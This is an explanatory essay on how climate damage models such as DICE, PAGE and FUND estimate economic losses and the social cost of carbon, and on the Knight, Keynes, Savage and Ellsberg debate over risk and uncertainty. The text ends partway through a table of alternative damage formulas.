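# Risk and uncertainty in climate damage models, and what average damage curves leave out

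## What a climate damage model calculates

A climate damage model estimates how much economic output a given amount of global warming will cost. Economists began building such models around 1990, and governments have since used them to judge whether regulations that cut emissions are worth their cost. The damage estimate is usually part of an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, its emissions, the climate and the resulting economic damage. Economists commonly report the result as a damage curve, which plots expected damage against time or temperature. Expected damage is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Much of the dispute over these models is about how well a smooth curve of averages can guide people preparing for damage that will not rise smoothly.

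### One run of the DICE model

The most widely used integrated assessment model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes its 2023 version. The model treats the world as one economy that makes a single all-purpose good, and it runs in five-year steps.

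A run starts with production. Capital, labour and productivity combine in a standard formula to give gross output:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the labour force and A is productivity. The modellers set the paths of population and productivity in advance.

Economic output produces carbon dioxide emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, start the model at about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide per thousand dollars of output. That ratio falls at first by 1.5% a year as technology improves. Changes in land use add more carbon dioxide, and climate policy cuts the total by about 5% under the policies in force when they wrote.

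Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and the share that stays grows as the land and oceans fill up with carbon. In the model, each doubling of the atmospheric concentration adds 3.93 watts of heating per square metre, which eventually warms the surface by 3.0°C. About 1.7°C of that warming comes quickly, with a time constant of roughly four years. The other 1.3°C comes as the deep ocean warms, with a time constant of 236 years. Much of the harm from burning a tonne of coal therefore falls on people born after it was burned.

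Next, the damage function converts warming into the fraction of output that the economy loses. The model also subtracts the cost of cutting emissions, and people consume or invest the rest. If gross output is $100 trillion and the loss from warming is 3.1%, $96.9 trillion is left before subtracting the cost of cutting emissions. If people save a fifth of their income, the loss lowers investment that year by about $0.6 trillion. The economy enters the next period with less capital, so it produces less and emits slightly less, and the model repeats the calculation from there.

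The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) set out how US agencies should value emissions. It found that letting losses carry forward into later years raised the estimated harm from an extra tonne of emissions by about 25% in the version of DICE then in use.

Nordhaus built DICE mainly to find the policy that yields the greatest total welfare, but modellers can also use it to project the effects of existing policy. Barrage and Nordhaus project 3.6°C of warming in 2100 and an annual loss of 4.4% of output if the policies of 2023 continue indefinitely. These figures fall to 2.6°C and 2.3% under the policy that best balances costs and benefits in their model.

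### The damage function

For all the machinery around it, the damage function in DICE is one line long:

D = ψT²

D is the fraction of output lost, T is the rise in global average temperature since 1765, and ψ (psi) is a coefficient that the modellers choose to fit the evidence. The full equation also has a linear term in T, but its coefficient is zero. Barrage and Nordhaus give ψ as 0.003467 in the working paper, and the losses in the published article (3.1% at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C) match that value.

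At 1°C of warming, the loss is 0.003467 × 1, or about 0.35% of output. At 2°C it is 0.003467 × 4, about 1.4%, and at 3°C it is 0.003467 × 9, about 3.1%. Because the formula squares the temperature, each additional degree reduces output by more than the one before. The slope of the curve is 2ψT, so an extra tenth of a degree does about three times as much damage at 3°C of warming as at 1°C.

The 3.1% is the sum of three items: 1.62 percentage points from a survey of published studies, 1 point from a separate study of tipping points (thresholds in the climate system), and half a point that the modellers added for what the studies leave out. Barrage and Nordhaus list biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest among the things that the surveyed studies generally omit. The best-known damage formula has no separate term for extreme events, although they are what many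 people picture when they think of climate damage.

Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the curve to warming of between 1 and 4°C and warn against using it much beyond that range. At 6°C it gives a loss of 12.5% of output. The economist Martin Weitzman thought such figures implausibly low and proposed an extra term that would raise the loss at 6°C to half of all output (Cai 2020, *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*). Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6°C, so there are no data to show which estimate is closer.

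Damage estimates differ at 3°C as well as at 6°C. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran DICE with an alternative damage function in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 9%. Van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta (2023), in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, used models of physical impacts to estimate a loss of 10% to 12% of GDP in 2100 with 3°C of warming. That is more than three times the standard DICE estimate, at a temperature well inside the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their curve.

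### PAGE and FUND

Two other models are about as old. Chris Hope of Cambridge developed PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) in 1991, and Richard Tol developed FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) in the early 1990s. In both models, a loss in one year does not affect GDP in later years.

*The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model* (Hope, 2011) divides the world into eight regions and gives most inputs a range of possible values instead of a single one. The model also includes a chance of a large "discontinuity", such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. In the previous version, some combinations of inputs could produce losses of more than 100% of GDP, so Hope changed the shape of the damage curve to keep losses below that.

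FUND has sixteen regions and runs in yearly steps from 1950 to 2300. *FUND Documentation* (Anthoff and Tol, 2016) treats agriculture, energy use, sea level rise, several kinds of disease and two kinds of storm separately rather than with one formula. Some of the effects are gains, especially in farming at low levels of warming, and the model does not explicitly include a catastrophe.

These choices have large effects on the totals. According to the National Academies' *Damages Module*, a 2017 review for the US government, DICE and PAGE gave global damages in 2100 about four times those from FUND when all three started from the same climate and economy.

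### What the social cost of carbon is for

Governments mostly use the damage curve through a figure that economists derive from it, the social cost of carbon. This is the monetary value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Modellers can find it by running a model twice, the second time with an extra pulse of emissions. They take the difference in damages year by year, discount it to a present value, and divide by the size of the pulse. The social cost of carbon therefore depends more on the slope of the damage curve than on its height.

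DICE-2023 estimates the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, at $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 if policy stays unchanged. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. Barrage and Nordhaus get $32 with a constant rate of 5% a year and $485 with a rate of 1%.

The social cost of carbon differs from the ideal carbon price, though the two are easy to confuse. Stoerk, Wagner and Ward (2018) point out in *Recommendations for Improving the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainty in Economic Estimates* that the social cost is calculated for the path emissions are actually on, and the ideal price for the best available path. In DICE-2023, a tonne emitted in 2020 does $50 of damage on the best path, less than on the actual path, because there is less warming for it to add to.

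The social cost of carbon is mainly used to evaluate regulations. Under the 2010 US guidance, an agency multiplied the tonnes of carbon dioxide a rule would avoid in a given year by the social cost per tonne for that year. At the central value of $21, a rule that avoided a million tonnes in 2010 was credited with a benefit of $21 million to set against its costs. The Interagency Working Group intended this method for rules with a small effect on world emissions and left open whether the figure suits large policies. The concept is still used in politics. In October, Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that a US governor's new energy plan refers to it.

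### An average and the years behind it

A loss of 3.1% can represent very different futures. In an example with invented numbers, only four losses are possible in a single year in a world 3°C warmer.

| Loss of output | Probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 0.55% |
| 3% | 25% | 0.75% |
| 6% | 15% | 0.90% |
| 18% | 5% | 0.90% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **3.10%** |

The first two columns form a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. The third column adds up to the expected value, 3.1%, which is also the DICE figure for 3°C. None of the four possible outcomes is a loss of 3.1%. The year's loss is more likely than not to be much smaller than this average, but there is a one in twenty chance that it would be about six times as large.

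The 90th percentile is the smallest loss for which the chance of losing that much or less is at least 90%. Here it is 6% of output, since the chance of losing 3% or less is only 80% and the chance of losing 6% or less is 95%. The 50th percentile, or median, is a loss of 1%. An exceedance probability is the chance that the loss in a given year is larger than a stated amount. In this example, the chance of losing more than 5% is 20%.

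Official estimates have sometimes included percentiles as well as averages. The 2010 US guidance gave agencies the average social cost of carbon at each of three discount rates, plus the 95th percentile at the middle rate. At that rate, the average was $21 a tonne and the 95th percentile was $65. More recently, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* put the average at $185 a tonne, with a range from $44 at the 5th percentile to $413 at the 95th. These percentiles describe uncertainty about total harm over a very long period, so they don't show how likely severe harm is in a particular year, such as 2060.

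In the DICE damage curve, the loss at 2°C is 1.4% of output whether or not the harvests fail, because the formula has no term for the weather of a particular year. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, notes more generally that DICE is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, and so ignores random events in the economy and the climate. Barrage and Nordhaus do allow for some risk in the 2023 version of DICE through the discount rate, which changes what a future loss is worth today but not the loss at each temperature.

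This treatment smooths out even catastrophic losses. In the DICE version behind the 2010 US guidance, Nordhaus added the expected value of unlikely but very large losses to the ordinary damage. The same method would turn the 5% chance of losing 18% of output in the last row of the table into a certain loss of 0.9%. That is sensible for some purposes, but it might not suit a finance minister who has to keep a country solvent if the 18% loss occurs.

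PAGE does produce distributions, because Hope's method repeats the calculation many times with different inputs. Most of the spread comes from inputs whose true values nobody knows, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and little of it comes from chance variation between years. The probabilities of those inputs, like the ones in the table, also need a source. Can anyone know them, or are they a case of what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, as distinct from measurable risk? If someone can put usable numbers on them, what does the average leave out about the individual years people have to live through?

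## Knight's distinction and the dispute over it

Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in order to explain profit. Economic theory held that competition pushes the price of a good down to the cost of making it, which should leave a business owner with nothing after paying workers, landlords and lenders. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, started from the fact that owners commit to those costs before they know what price the product will sell for. He argued that competition would remove the profit if owners could foresee the price, or even if they knew only the probability of each possible price, so chance with known probabilities could not explain profit.

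### Dice, fires and factories

Someone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that the chance of rolling a six is one in six. Knight called this a priori probability, and thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find it. He remarked that business hardly ever offers an example of this kind of probability.

An insurer has to estimate the chance that a building burns down by counting fires among similar buildings, because reasoning alone can't determine it. The result is a statistical probability, and its quality depends on how similar the buildings are. Buildings are never as alike as two throws of a die, so insurers divide them into ever narrower classes and then adjust the rate for the particular building.

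Knight then turned to a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can do plenty of arithmetic, but the decision is so unlike earlier ones that there is no class of cases in which to count successes and failures, so the result is an estimate. The manufacturer probably also has a view about how likely the estimate is to be right. Knight insisted that people form such views and act on them, and denied only that the probability they assign measures anything objective.

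People can pool risks that have a priori or statistical probabilities. Some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, and nobody can predict which, but a large producer loses nearly the same share every year and adds the loss to the price, like the cost of labour. Insurance pools losses for people who each have only one item at risk, such as a house. Suppose 10,000 households each have a $300,000 house with a 1-in-500 chance of burning down in a year. The insurer can expect about 20 fires, usually between 15 and 25, and each household can exchange a small chance of ruin for a premium of $600 plus a share of the insurer's expenses. Every competitor in a trade can buy the same protection, so the premium becomes an ordinary cost and nobody profits from the risk. Knight concluded that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

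An insurer has no such table for the factory decision. Insurance would also create what insurers call moral hazard, because an owner insured against bad decisions has less reason to avoid them, and the insurer can't check the owner's reasoning. The owner therefore has to bear the uncertainty, and makes a profit or a loss depending on how good the judgement proves to be. Knight used "risk" only for cases where the chances can be measured, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't.

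Knight also noted that fires spread, so losses tend to come in groups and pooling works less well than it would if losses were independent. Warming raises the odds of loss in many countries at once, which makes climate damage hard to pool even where the probabilities are well known. He conceded that when someone faces a single isolated decision, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to what they do. A 30% chance calculated from past cases leads to the same choice as a 30% chance judged by feel. Because there is only one planet to warm, this looks like a problem for anyone who wants to apply his distinction to climate policy.

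### Keynes and the underwriters

John Maynard Keynes made a similar complaint about numerical probability in *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year (1921). He argued that Lloyd's of London's willingness to quote a price to insure almost anything did not show that every probability is a number. In August 1912, Lloyd's charged 60% of the sum insured to cover a victory for Woodrow Wilson in the US presidential election, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal cover on each man was sure of a 10% profit without holding any opinion about who would win. After the steamer Waratah disappeared in South African waters, the rate for reinsuring her rose from 75% to 83% and then fell to 78% as search ships sailed and a piece of wreckage turned up.

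Keynes doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would always name the same figure. He thought a premium shows only that the underwriter puts the chance somewhere below it. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, there may not even be an answer to whether rain is more likely than not, and he advised deciding on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

Keynes also noticed that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers and another holds them in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing white is one half for each urn, but the figure for the first urn rests on more evidence. Keynes called this the weight of the argument. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. He admitted that he found it hard to think of a clear example in which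 weight should change what anyone does.

Keynes (1937) was blunter in *The General Theory of Employment*, where he graded future events by how much anyone could know about them. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly so, and the weather is "only moderately uncertain". His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, he argued, so they behave as if they had multiplied each possible outcome by its probability and added up the results.

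### Probabilities read off from choices

Some later thinkers considered it enough that people act as if they assign probabilities to uncertain events. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected Keynes's theory of probability and proposed to measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept.

Suppose a person would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if next summer is the hottest on record, and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it is not. A dealer can sell this person both tickets for $120 and pay out $100 whatever happens, leaving the person $20 poorer. To avoid a sure loss, the person has to choose prices that obey the laws of probability, such as $60 and $40. The Lloyd's election quotes involve the same arithmetic, viewed here from the customer's side. Keynes concluded that the broker's prices were not probabilities, while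 Ramsey concluded that a bettor's prices must be probabilities if the bettor is consistent.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same position. He held that a probability describes a person's state of belief, not the dice or the buildings, so it makes no difference whether the probability is based on a table of past fires. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, this approach makes risk and uncertainty indistinguishable.

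In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended the argument beyond bets. He assumed only that a person can rank possible actions, and he listed six conditions (axioms) that a rational ranking should meet. The economists Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, call one of these conditions, the sure-thing principle, crucial. Under this principle, if two actions give the same result when a given event does not happen, that result should not affect the choice between them. In an example Heal and Millner borrow, one bet on a horse gives a trip to Paris if it wins, another gives a trip to London, and both give a trip to Rome if it loses. Someone who prefers the Paris bet should still prefer it if Los Angeles replaces Rome in both.

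Savage proved that anyone who meets all six conditions ranks actions by their expected utility:

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Each u is the value the person puts on the result in one possible state of the world, and each p is the weight on that state. The weights obey the rules of probability, and only one set of them fits the person's choices. The best-known earlier theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, took the probabilities as given. Savage derived them from the choices alone, so his theorem applies equally to the factory owner and the roulette player.

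Many economists thought this settled the dispute. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, an essay that defends Knight and Keynes, quotes Milton Friedman refusing to use Knight's distinction. He followed Savage in thinking economists could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

The reply in SUERF's essay is that rational people do not bet on most things, and someone who turns down both of the dealer's tickets loses nothing. That is a fair answer for a private person but is weaker for a government, since leaving emissions alone is also a choice with consequences. A better reply comes from Keynes's point about premiums. Suppose a city spends $1 million on a sea wall that would prevent a loss of $20 million, and cares only about the expected cost. We can infer from its choice that it puts the chance of that loss above 5%, but not whether it believes 6% or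 60%, or has any exact figure in mind. To derive a single number, Savage needs the city to rank every imaginable action, including thousands it will never consider.

### Did Knight mean something else?

Friedman may have been rejecting a view that Knight never held. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that Knight shared the modern assumption that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. They think he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse, for reasons such as moral hazard and adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy.

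Knight's text gives LeRoy and Singell a good deal of support. He thought that people express their opinions as fractions, and even proposed "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty. He also wrote that uniqueness alone does not explain why so many business risks go uninsured, and used moral hazard to explain the rest. But in the same passage he calls the typical business risk uninsurable because it is unmeasurable, and unmeasurable because nobody can classify it, so the failure of insurance follows from the lack of a sound probability. LeRoy and Singell seem right that Knight never denied that people assign probabilities. They go too far if they mean that he thought the origin of those probabilities unimportant, because he spent a whole chapter on where probabilities come from.

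Savage's theorem therefore does not contradict Knight as directly as Friedman supposed. Knight could accept Savage's result that a consistent person assigns some probability to the factory's success. But the theorem does not show whether the owner's probability deserves the same trust as a fire insurer's.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) supplied the example that Keynes could not find forty years earlier. He described choices in which, he argued, many reasonable people neither follow Savage's conditions nor wish to. The best known uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 for certain colours.

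| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose A over B and D over C. Each choice looks sensible, but no single probability for black is consistent with both.

To see why, let b be a person's probability that the ball is black. Red has a probability of 1/3, so yellow has a probability of 2/3 − b. Bet A wins with probability 1/3 and bet B with probability b, so a person who prefers A must believe that b is less than 1/3. Bet C wins on red or yellow, with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b), or 1 − b. Bet D wins on black or yellow, with probability 2/3 whatever b is. A person who prefers D must therefore believe that 2/3 is more than 1 − b, which means that b is more than 1/3, so no value of b is consistent with preferring both A and D.

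Dislike of ordinary risk can't explain the pattern. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so however much the person values $100, the better bet is the one with the higher chance of winning. The choices break the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome on which two bets pay the same shouldn't affect the choice between them. The only difference between the first choice and the second is that yellow pays nothing in both A and B and $100 in both C and D.

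People seem to want to know the odds. Bet A wins on exactly 30 balls and D on exactly 60, but B could win on anything from 0 to 60 and C on anything from 30 to 90. Decision theorists call the missing information ambiguity, and the preference for A and D ambiguity aversion. This preference is an example of Keynes's weight of evidence affecting a decision. Heal and Millner cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which many people stuck to their choices after hearing how they broke the principle, so the preference is not just a mistake that people correct once someone points it out.

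### Is it rational to depart from expected utility?

People can persist in a choice and still be mistaken, so the urn example alone cannot establish that governments should care about ambiguity. Heal and Millner don't claim that it does. They consider the example artificially neat and see nothing irrational in obeying the sure-thing principle there. They argue instead from the state of climate knowledge.

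There are many plausible models of the climate and the economy, and expected utility theory requires a decision maker to merge them into one probability distribution. Election forecasters can combine opinion polls by weighting each pollster by its past accuracy, and the result often beats any single poll. Heal and Millner give three reasons why this does not work for integrated assessment models. The world has warmed too little so far for the effect of warming on growth to stand out in the data. Many of the key inputs, such as future productivity, are scenarios that the modellers wrote by hand, so there is no relationship to test. And a model that fits the last century might still fail in the next, because theories of long-run growth have explained the past much better than they have predicted the future.

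The weights in any merged distribution therefore come largely from the analyst's judgement. Expected utility then treats the merged distribution exactly like one from a single, thoroughly tested model. Heal and Millner object to this loss of information. They distinguish internal coherence, where each axiom looks attractive by itself, from external coherence, where the axioms give sensible advice when applied to a real problem. They argue that economists have paid too much attention to internal coherence. If a set of axioms requires a government to act as though it knew something it does not know, that is a reason to doubt the axioms, at least for that problem.

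A decision maker who agrees has to give up one of Savage's conditions. One option is to drop the requirement to rank every pair of actions. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory in which one policy ranks above another only if it does better under every plausible probability distribution. Heal and Millner find this honest but too cautious, since it gives no ranking if a policy does better under 999 distributions out of 1,000 and worse under one. They prefer to drop the sure-thing principle and use decision rules that work with several distributions at once.

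Critics complain that such rules build a dislike of uncertainty into their axioms, whereas Savage took no position on it. Heal and Millner answer that anyone applying Savage's theory assumes the same sort of dislike when choosing a utility function, so the two approaches make the same value judgement at different stages. This seems right. They also point out that, contrary to common belief, only some of these theories merely describe how people behave. Savage himself recommended a different rule for cases with very little information.

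A more troubling objection, which Heal and Millner confine to a footnote, is that new information can make people want to reverse their choices in ways they could have foreseen. In Ellsberg's urn example, suppose someone prefers D to C and takes D. An assistant then announces that the ball is not yellow. D now wins only on black and C only on red, which is the same as the choice between B and A, so the person wants to swap D for C. If the assistant had announced yellow, both bets would have paid and there would have been no reason to swap. The person therefore chose D knowing that one announcement would make it look worse than C and that neither could make it look better. Climate policy is a long series of decisions with new information arriving between them, so a rule that leads to such reversals could be expensive. Some versions of the theory avoid them, one by restricting the sets of probabilities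 that a person may hold.

Heal and Millner concede that someone might consider all this and still side with Savage, accepting arbitrary probabilities in order to stay consistent. They call that view defensible but hard to accept when giving objective advice to the public. They would keep expected utility for private decisions and for public ones with small effects, much as surveyors still use Euclid's geometry on a curved Earth. Their argument makes a good case that departing from expected utility is a reasonable option in climate policy, but it does not show that everyone who keeps using it is unreasonable.

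### A difference of degree

Knight wrote that the difference between a statistical probability and an estimate is "a matter of degree only", although his definitions suggest two separate categories. No class of buildings is perfectly uniform, and hardly any decision is so new that nothing resembles it. Lloyd's insured businesses against the postponement of a coronation, and insured the weather in places that had no weather records. Knight observed that cautious and competent underwriters covered their losses even on contracts like these. Keynes's scale, which runs from roulette through the weather to the price of copper, also has no sharp break. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating measurable risk as a special case and uncertainty as a matter of degree.

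Savage's followers may point out that nobody has to refuse to give a probability if there is nearly always some basis for one. But the difference between risk and uncertainty can be large enough to matter even if it is one of degree. Keynes's example of the two brokers suggests measuring it by giving the same evidence to two competent people who work separately, then comparing their figures. Their estimates of the chance of a house fire will be close. For the chance that copper doubles in price within twenty years, one might reasonably say 10% and the other 40%, and neither could show that the other had made an error. A probability is closer to Knight's uncertainty the more it depends on who supplied it.

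### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Knight's distinction is often confused with another, between doubt that comes from chance variation, which would remain even if the right model were known, and doubt that comes from not knowing which model is right. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, divide the doubt about climate policy into three layers along these lines: what will happen even if the right model is known, which of the available models is right, and whether the right model is among them.

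The distinction between risk and uncertainty differs from the one between chance variation and lack of knowledge, though Knight encouraged readers to equate them by linking sound probabilities to factors that are "really indeterminate". Once a die has landed under a cup, the onlooker lacks only knowledge of the result, yet a probability of one in six is as well founded as it was before the throw. The rainfall of a particular year in a world 4°C warmer is chance variation, but nobody has records of such a world from which to count how often a drought occurs. Ellsberg's urn involves both chance and lack of knowledge, because the draw is random and the mix of black and yellow balls is unknown.

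Risk and uncertainty also build up differently over time. Suppose that severe losses occur in either 2% or 10% of years, and a planner considers the two rates equally likely. The chance of severe losses next year is then 6%, and, as Knight conceded for single cases, it makes no difference that this figure is an average of two possible rates.

Over thirty years, a planner's doubt about the annual chance of a severe loss makes a large difference. If the chance were known to be 6% every year, and one year did not affect the next, there would be a 16% chance of no severe loss and a 3% chance of five or more. If the planner instead thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, those figures become 29% and 9%. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over the years, but a mistaken belief about the climate affects the estimate for every year. So the origin of a probability matters to a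 government that has to plan for decades, even though there is only one planet. Savage's theory can handle this example because the planner has put a probability on each rate. But the planner still has to separate doubt about the rate from year-to-year luck to get the right answer, and needs some basis for giving the two rates even odds.

### How well founded are the parts of a damage estimate?

An estimate of climate damage in a future year combines several quantities, and some have far better evidence behind them than others.

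| Part of the estimate | Main source of doubt | Would two competent analysts give similar probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather in a given year | Chance variation | Yes, for a climate like the recent one |
| Climate sensitivity | Lack of knowledge | Roughly, with more disagreement about high values |
| Damage at 4°C | Lack of knowledge | No |
| Future society | Lack of knowledge, and choices not yet made | No |

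Weather comes closest to Knight's example of fire insurance. Many places have long weather records, and climate scientists can add to them by running a single model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a spread of possible weather. But as Knight would have recognised, a count is only useful if the cases are similar enough to group together, and as the world warms, the years of the twentieth century become a worse guide to the years ahead. The figures are also less reliable for smaller areas. Heal and Millner point out that scientists know much more about changes in the global average temperature than about changes in a particular country or county.

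Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. DICE sets it at 3.0°C. It is a fixed, or nearly fixed, property of the Earth, and the uncertainty about it comes entirely from lack of knowledge, much of it about how clouds respond to warming. The physics behind the estimates has passed many tests in other settings. Even so, published studies give different probability distributions, and because they use related data and similar assumptions, nobody can say how far they confirm one another. A related measure, the warming from each trillion tonnes of carbon emitted, gives an idea of the spread. Evidence has narrowed its range, but Damon Matthews and colleagues, whose results Berger and Marinacci reproduce, still put it at between 1.0 and 2.1°C and could not exclude higher values.

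The evidence for damage at 4°C is much thinner. DICE gives a loss of 5.5% of output at that temperature, which is the upper limit of its fitted range. Economists have measured how hot years affect output and growth, but only with about fifty years of data from a fairly stable climate. Heal and Millner think such results are at best indicative of the effects of a different climate. They describe the way models represent damage as largely ad hoc, based on convenience and habit. Estimates already differ more than threefold at 3°C, where there should be less room for disagreement. A probability distribution for the loss at 4°C is an estimate in Knight's sense, and mostly reflects the beliefs of the person who drew it up.

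The future state of society most resembles the things on Keynes's list of what nobody knows. In 1937 he thought nobody could calculate the position of wealth-owners in 1970, and damage models extend much further ahead, to 2100 and later. Their figures for population, productivity and technology that far ahead are mostly the modellers' own scenarios. Emissions also depend on policy, and a government can hardly treat its own future decisions as random draws. Heal and Millner class disagreements about how much weight to give future generations as disputes about values, which probabilities cannot represent.

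The chance that climate damage will exceed 10% of output in 2080 depends on all these parts. Two modellers could use the same weather records and climate physics and still publish very different estimates of it.

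## How models put probabilities on what they do not know

Modellers disagree about how much damage 4°C of warming would do, but most of those who publish probabilities for it use the same method, called Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input they are unsure about a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value for each at random. They run the model with those values, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the average result, often with a range around it. The results are only as reliable as the probabilities chosen for the inputs.

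### Thousands of runs

Suppose warming in 2100 is the only uncertain input, and three draws give 2, 3 and 4°C. The DICE formula turns these into losses of 1.4%, 3.1% and 5.5% of output, which average about 3.4%. A single run at the average temperature, 3°C, gives 3.1%. The average loss is higher because the formula squares the temperature, so the loss rises more between 3 and 4°C than it does between 2 and 3°C.

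The same thing happens in full-sized models. *National social cost of carbon* (Hwang and Tol, 2025) divides the FUND model into 198 countries and runs it 1,000 times, varying inputs for the climate, the economy and each country's vulnerability. Allowing for this uncertainty usually raises the estimated harm that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to a country.

*Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes drawing uncertain inputs at random as the most common way for integrated assessment models to deal with uncertainty, but criticises how modellers usually do it. Many draw each input independently, although some are physically linked. For instance, a high climate sensitivity fits the warming measured so far better if the oceans have been absorbing heat quickly. Independent draws will sometimes combine high sensitivity with slow heat absorption,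 which implies much more warming by now than has been measured.

Each run also assumes perfect knowledge. If a modeller looks for the best policy in a run where the climate sensitivity is 4.5°C, the imaginary planner knows that figure from the first year and cuts emissions accordingly. Real governments have to choose before they know the figure, and revise their choices as evidence comes in. Rising and colleagues add that modellers could also use the method to represent year-to-year climate variation and extreme events, but few do.

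### Where the probabilities come from

For its 2010 estimate of the social cost of carbon, the US government used a probability distribution for climate sensitivity that combined physics, expert opinion and a cut-off. The Interagency Working Group wanted a curve with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5°C. These figures reflected the judgement of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The group ruled out values above 10°C, compared four families of curves that could meet the conditions, and chose one that the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had proposed. New evidence can correct such a distribution, and according to Cai, the IPCC's likely range had narrowed to between 2.5 and 4.0°C by 2021.

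The group had less evidence for other inputs. It ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with five scenarios for population, output and emissions, and gave each of the fifteen combinations of model and scenario the same weight, though nobody had evidence that each scenario had a one in five chance of coming true. People often use equal weights when they have no reason to prefer one possibility to another. In Ellsberg's urn, that would mean assuming that exactly 30 of the balls are black. But the group put no probabilities on its three discount rates.

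Apart from climate sensitivity, the group left the models' own inputs as their developers had set them. DICE used fixed values for these, while PAGE and FUND used distributions. In PAGE, Hope describes most uncertain inputs with three numbers, for its minimum, most likely and maximum values. In the 2009 version of the model, a large discontinuity such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet becomes possible at about 3°C of warming, and its probability then rises by 20 percentage points for each further degree, with a range of 10 to 30. There is no record of past discontinuities in a modern economy from which to calculate the 20-point figure, so it is an estimate of the kind Knight's factory owner makes.

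Knightian uncertainty becomes risk when someone writes down the distribution. The simulation then handles the 10-to-30 range the same way as the climate sensitivity or the throw of a die. Readers cannot tell from the final histogram which part of its width came from measurements and which part came from one person's judgement.

Modellers sometimes limit a model's results as well as choosing its inputs. In a few of Hwang and Tol's runs, random population paths shrank some countries to the model's minimum size, which produced extremely high or low costs. They therefore limited each country's social cost of carbon to within $200 of zero. This is a sensible way to deal with an artefact, but the limit also determines how extreme the reported values can be.

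More data can widen a distribution. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Total Economic Impact of Climate Change*, Tol (2022) added new studies to earlier literature surveys and got a much wider confidence interval, skewed towards worse outcomes, so the earlier estimates were evidently too confident. Records of past weather are another source of uncertainty. According to *Observational uncertainty is the primary source of climate uncertainty in impacts projections*, differences between these records contribute more to the spread of projected deaths and economic growth than differences across or within climate models.

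Morris reports in *Reconciling Widely Varying Estimates of the Global Economic Impacts from Climate Change* that experts' estimates also vary widely, so asking experts does not resolve the uncertainty. Tol found that expert surveys gave the most pessimistic results, while econometric studies, which use statistics on past weather and output, gave the most optimistic.

### Doubt about the equation

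All of this concerns the values of inputs. Cai distinguishes parameter uncertainty, where a quantity has a fixed but unknown value, from structural uncertainty, which arises because a model's equations simplify or misrepresent the system. For example, the 2023 version of DICE replaced the climate equations of the 2016 version, and no amount of sampling the old parameters would have produced the new equations.

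Hwang and Tol show how much the form of a damage function can matter. In place of FUND's sector-by-sector calculation, they tried eight simple formulas, all fitted to the same collection of damage estimates, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Form of the damage formula | Social cost of carbon ($ per tonne of CO₂) |
|---|---|
| Exponential in T | 1.1 |
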